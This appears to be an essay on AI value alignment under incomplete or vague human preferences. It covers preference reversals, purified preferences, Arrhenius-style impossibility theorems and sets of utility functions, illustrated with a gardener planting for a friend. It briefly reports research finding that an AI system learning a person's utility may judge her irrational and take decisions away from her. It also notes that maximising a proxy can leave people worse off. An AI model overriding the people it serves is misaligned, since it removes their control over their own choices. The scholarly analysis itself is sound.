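Taken at face value, these answers form a cycle. Suppose a player prices the riskier bet at 12 chips and the safer one at 8, but would rather have the safer one. The player then treats the riskier bet as equal to 12 chips, 12 chips as better than 8, and 8 chips as equal to the safer bet, yet prefers the safer bet to the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971) had described how to exploit this. A trader sells the player the riskier bet for 12 chips, swaps it for the safer one, and buys that back for 8. The trader now has both bets again and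 4 of the player's chips.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds, while people choosing between two bets have no such starting point. If so, how people rank the bets depends partly on which question they are asked, and Lichtenstein and Slovic warn against inferring utilities from either kind of answer. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* (López-Pérez and Spiegelman, 2024) reports that making the bets easier to compare during the pricing task did not reduce the number of reversals.

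Random error could explain part of the pattern. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the safer bet and chooses it 90% of the time, but prices it higher only 55% of the time because pricing is harder. If the errors are independent, about 40% of all pairs of answers will show the usual reversal and about 6% the opposite one, even though nobody's preferences have changed. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) found that 80–90% of 747 experiments were compatible with stable preferences and noisy answers.

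A more demanding test gave a different result. It used 424 of the experiments, in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. With the data divided into 84 groups, the test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of them. People were more cautious when choosing in roughly half of the groups, and more cautious when pricing in the other half. The test assumes that errors and differences between people are independent and normally distributed, so some rejections may have occurred because that assumption is wrong. The evidence suggests that preferences often depend on how people are asked about them, but not always in the direction that the casino results had seemed to show.

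### The inner rational agent

Many economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would prefer if they reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that these economists implicitly model a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this model, the inner agent has coherent preferences, but the shell distorts them before they affect behaviour.

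Applying the approach to the casino requires deciding whether the choice or the price was the mistake. The explanation of the reversals describes one mental process for choosing and another for pricing, and neither requires a hidden set of correct values. Lichtenstein and Slovic still thought that people's shortcuts may misrepresent an underlying system of values, but their data can't show how that system would value the bets.

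*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purified preferences without assuming that people have an inner rational agent. The paper distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be ones that fit together, whether or not any part of the person reasons its way to them. This answers the objection that purified preferences rely on bad psychology, but coherence doesn't determine which preferences to keep. A player who prefers the safer bet and prices it higher is coherent, and so is one who prefers the riskier bet and prices that higher.

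Perhaps people would settle the matter themselves if they thought about it. In the 1971 study, the experimenter interviewed 11 people about their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the trader, and two insisted that their original answers expressed their true feelings. Most people evidently care about being consistent. But the experimenter was pressing them to change, so the interviews may have helped create the preferences they ended with.

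Idealised preferences are still often a better guide than actual ones. If the friend asks for foxgloves without knowing that they could poison the dog, few people would say that planting them gives the friend what the friend wants. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) favour models that link preferences to how people would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. If every reasonable course of reflection led the friend to the same complete ranking, that ranking could serve as the truth in the argument for a broad prior. But the friend might come to favour roses if they visited a rose garden first, and beans if they cooked with beans first. There would then be several idealised versions of the friend, and choosing among them would take a further judgement.

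### When principles conflict

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues from ethics that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a utility function in the strict sense. The argument uses theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that no complete ranking of possible populations satisfies certain attractive principles. In one of the theorems, the principles require each of the following:

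- Some population of very happy people, say with a welfare of 100 each, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
- Raising everyone in that population to 101 and adding many people with a welfare of 1 doesn't make things worse.
- If enough people are added, giving everyone a welfare of 2 instead is at least as good as this unequal result.
- Giving everyone 3 is better still.

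By the last three requirements, the large population at 3 is better than the original one at 100. By the first, it isn't.

Any complete ranking therefore violates at least one of the four requirements. If an agent spreads its probability over complete rankings, the probabilities of violating each requirement must add up to at least 1, so the largest is at least 25%. For a cycle of n comparisons, Eckersley proves that it is at least 1/n. The agent can instead leave some comparisons open, but it must leave at least two open, because transitivity along the rest of the cycle would settle a single one.

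These theorems show that a true utility function for populations would have to contradict something most people find obvious, so our intuitions are unreliable evidence about it. They don't prove that there is no correct ranking, because one of the principles may be false. Some philosophers, for example, accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one.

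Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find similar gaps in ordinary life. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The options differ so much in what is good and bad about them that the person may be unable to rank them, yet not consider them equally good. On this view, people construct preferences from judgements about things such as beauty, health or honesty. They evaluate the options in each respect, weigh the respects against each other as far as they can, and then decide. Anyone who represents these preferences with a utility function assumes that the weighing always succeeds.

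They would align AI systems with standards suited to each system's role and negotiated by the people affected, instead of with anyone's preferences. A gardener working for an absent friend would then consider what a good gardener should do in her position, such as keep the old trees alive and stay within the budget. She can be unsure about these standards too, and they can be vague, but they may rule out many bad plans without ranking all the good ones.

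### Making the answer right by definition

Armstrong replied to Demski that the right utility function is, by definition, whatever a chosen procedure produces from evidence about people. This definition would also give the weight on that function a clear meaning.

This definition leaves open which procedure should be used to infer preferences. In the casino's 185 reversals, inferring preferences from choices implies that the player preferred the safer bet, while inferring them from prices implies the opposite. Each conclusion is correct by its own definition. An agent certain that the player preferred the safer bet would have no loss by the choice-based definition, but could have the largest possible loss by the price-based one. So the reply ensures that the hypothesis class contains the target, but only stipulates that the target is correct.

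One can defend a procedure by arguing that it gives sensible answers in clear cases, or that people would endorse it after reflection. But someone who would reject a procedure for giving a monstrous answer is judging it by something other than its own output. Armstrong adds that a procedure need not anticipate every future problem, as long as it will recognise each one as a problem when it arises. But if the procedure can recognise a problem, there must again be a standard that it could fail to meet.

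A stipulated target can still be useful because it replaces a question that may have no answer with one that designers can investigate. It also makes them state their normative assumptions openly. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that anyone who infers values from behaviour needs such assumptions. Demski prefers methods that don't assume a true hypothesis, partly because he thinks people don't have a utility function, "not exactly".

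Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, have a different reply. If there is a correct ranking of outcomes, an agent can give it more or less weight even if no one has ever held it. Eckersley notes that probabilities over complete rankings make sense on this view, even if the correct ranking is unknowable. But in that case no evidence can raise its weight, so the agent's weights depend entirely on the prior. Realism also doesn't imply that the correct ranking is complete, since the moral truth may be that neither of two outcomes is better. And the gardener could know the correct moral ranking without knowing whether her friend likes beans.

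### Deciding with a set of utility functions

If the friend's preferences are incomplete, a set of utility functions can represent them. Robert Aumann developed a theory of incomplete preferences in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok later proved, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001), that some set of utility functions represents preferences over lotteries if those preferences meet the other standard axioms and the possible prizes form a compact space, as any finite list does. The friend prefers one option to another when every function in the set gives it higher expected utility. When the functions rank the options differently, the friend reserves judgement, in the terms of *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026).

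Suppose the friend values a garden for its flowers and its food but has no settled way to weigh them against each other. One function in the set scores only the flowers, another scores only the food, and the rest are weighted averages of the two.

| Garden | Flowers | Food | Does another garden score higher on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roses | 0.90 | 0.10 | yes, roses with thyme |
| Roses with thyme | 0.95 | 0.15 | no |
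| Beans | 0.10 | 0.90 | no |
| Half roses, half beans | 0.60 | 0.60 | no |
| Lawn | 0.40 | 0.20 | yes, half and half |

The gardener can apply maximality with utility functions in place of priors. Maximality rules out plain roses and the lawn, because for each there is a single alternative with higher utility under every function. It allows half and half, although some other option has higher utility under each of the two basic functions.

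The example also shows that being unable to rank two options differs from being indifferent between them. If the friend were indifferent between roses and beans, adding thyme to the roses would make the friend prefer roses with thyme to beans. But the friend still can't rank the two, because beans still score far higher on the food function.

This test needs no common scale, since multiplying either function by ten doesn't change the result. But it leaves three gardens to choose from. Eckersley lists several things an agent could do then, including asking for supervision, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, and considers none of them ideal. A little more information about the friend may be enough to choose. If the agent knows that the friend puts between 40% and 50% of the weight on flowers, half and half has the highest weighted average throughout that range.

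If the gardener trades roses and thyme for beans, and later trades the beans for roses alone, neither trade is clearly bad, but she ends up with a garden that is worse by both functions than the one she started with. She can avoid this by never accepting an option that every function ranks below one she has already given up.

### Uncertain values and vague values

A gardener planting for a friend might give equal weight to flowers and food because the friend has a definite preference that the gardener doesn't know, or because the friend has no definite preference. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) draws a related distinction between indecisiveness in beliefs, represented by a set of probability distributions, and indecisiveness in tastes, represented by a set of utility functions.

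If the friend has a definite preference, a phone call can reveal it. Until then, planting roses has a 50% chance of being right, and the weights on flowers and food are probabilities that should change with evidence. If the friend has no definite preference, they can only honestly answer, "I'd like either, and I can't say which is better." Further calls won't move the weights toward a true answer, because there isn't one to find. The weights now express a decision about how to settle the question, so setting them at 60% and 40% isn't a forecast that could be wrong.

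Treating vague values as uncertain ones can mislead an agent that learns from choices. If the friend has to pick between roses and beans every year and picks each about half the time, an agent that models the friend as noisily rational will infer that the two are equally valuable and that adding a little thyme to either would make it the better choice. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to an AI system learning her utility, because she may choose differently each time. In their model, a system that treats a person as irrational has less reason to leave decisions to her, unless it also represents its own uncertainty about what she wants. They conclude that such systems must allow for incomplete preferences.

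### What remains of weight and loss

Vague values don't affect a prior over facts. The gardener can still learn whether her seeds are sound, and the theorems about prediction still limit her errors. For values, the argument needs a new measure of success, and unanimous preference is a weak test. An agent that cares only about flowers passes it, because any garden that is better by every function also has better flowers. The test mainly guards against hypotheses outside the friend's set, such as one that scores a garden by its number of plant labels.

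The limit on the loss from one decision can be adapted to give a stronger standard. Let W be the combined weight of all the hypotheses in the friend's set, and let u be their weighted average, which is also in the set if the set includes all averages of its members. The proof behind the one-half threshold applies to u as it did to the single true function, so with scores from 0 to 1,

loss measured by u ≤ (1 − W) / W

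If every function in the set is within ε of u on every garden, the loss measured by any of them is at most 2ε higher than the loss measured by u.

This restores part of the case for breadth. If a hundred acceptable functions each have a weight of 0.9%, W is 0.9 and the loss measured by their average is at most 0.11, even though each weight is far below one half. If the functions all lie within 0.05 of that average, the loss measured by any one of them is at most 0.21. But W falls if the prior also spreads weight over unacceptable functions. The limit is also of little use when the friend's values are very vague. In the flowers and food example, each basic function differs from their equal average by as much as 0.4, which adds 0.8 to the limit. Someone also has to decide which functions are acceptable and put them on a common scale.

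Some warnings about optimisation need even less than a set of utility functions. Neth shows how much structure each result about harmful proxies requires. One result, that maximising a proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they started, needs only a ranking, which can be incomplete. Suppose the friend would rather keep the present garden than have any garden whose well has run dry. If water is scarce and the gardener's objective doesn't include the well, maximising that objective will eventually leave the friend worse off, even if the friend can't say whether roses are better than beans.
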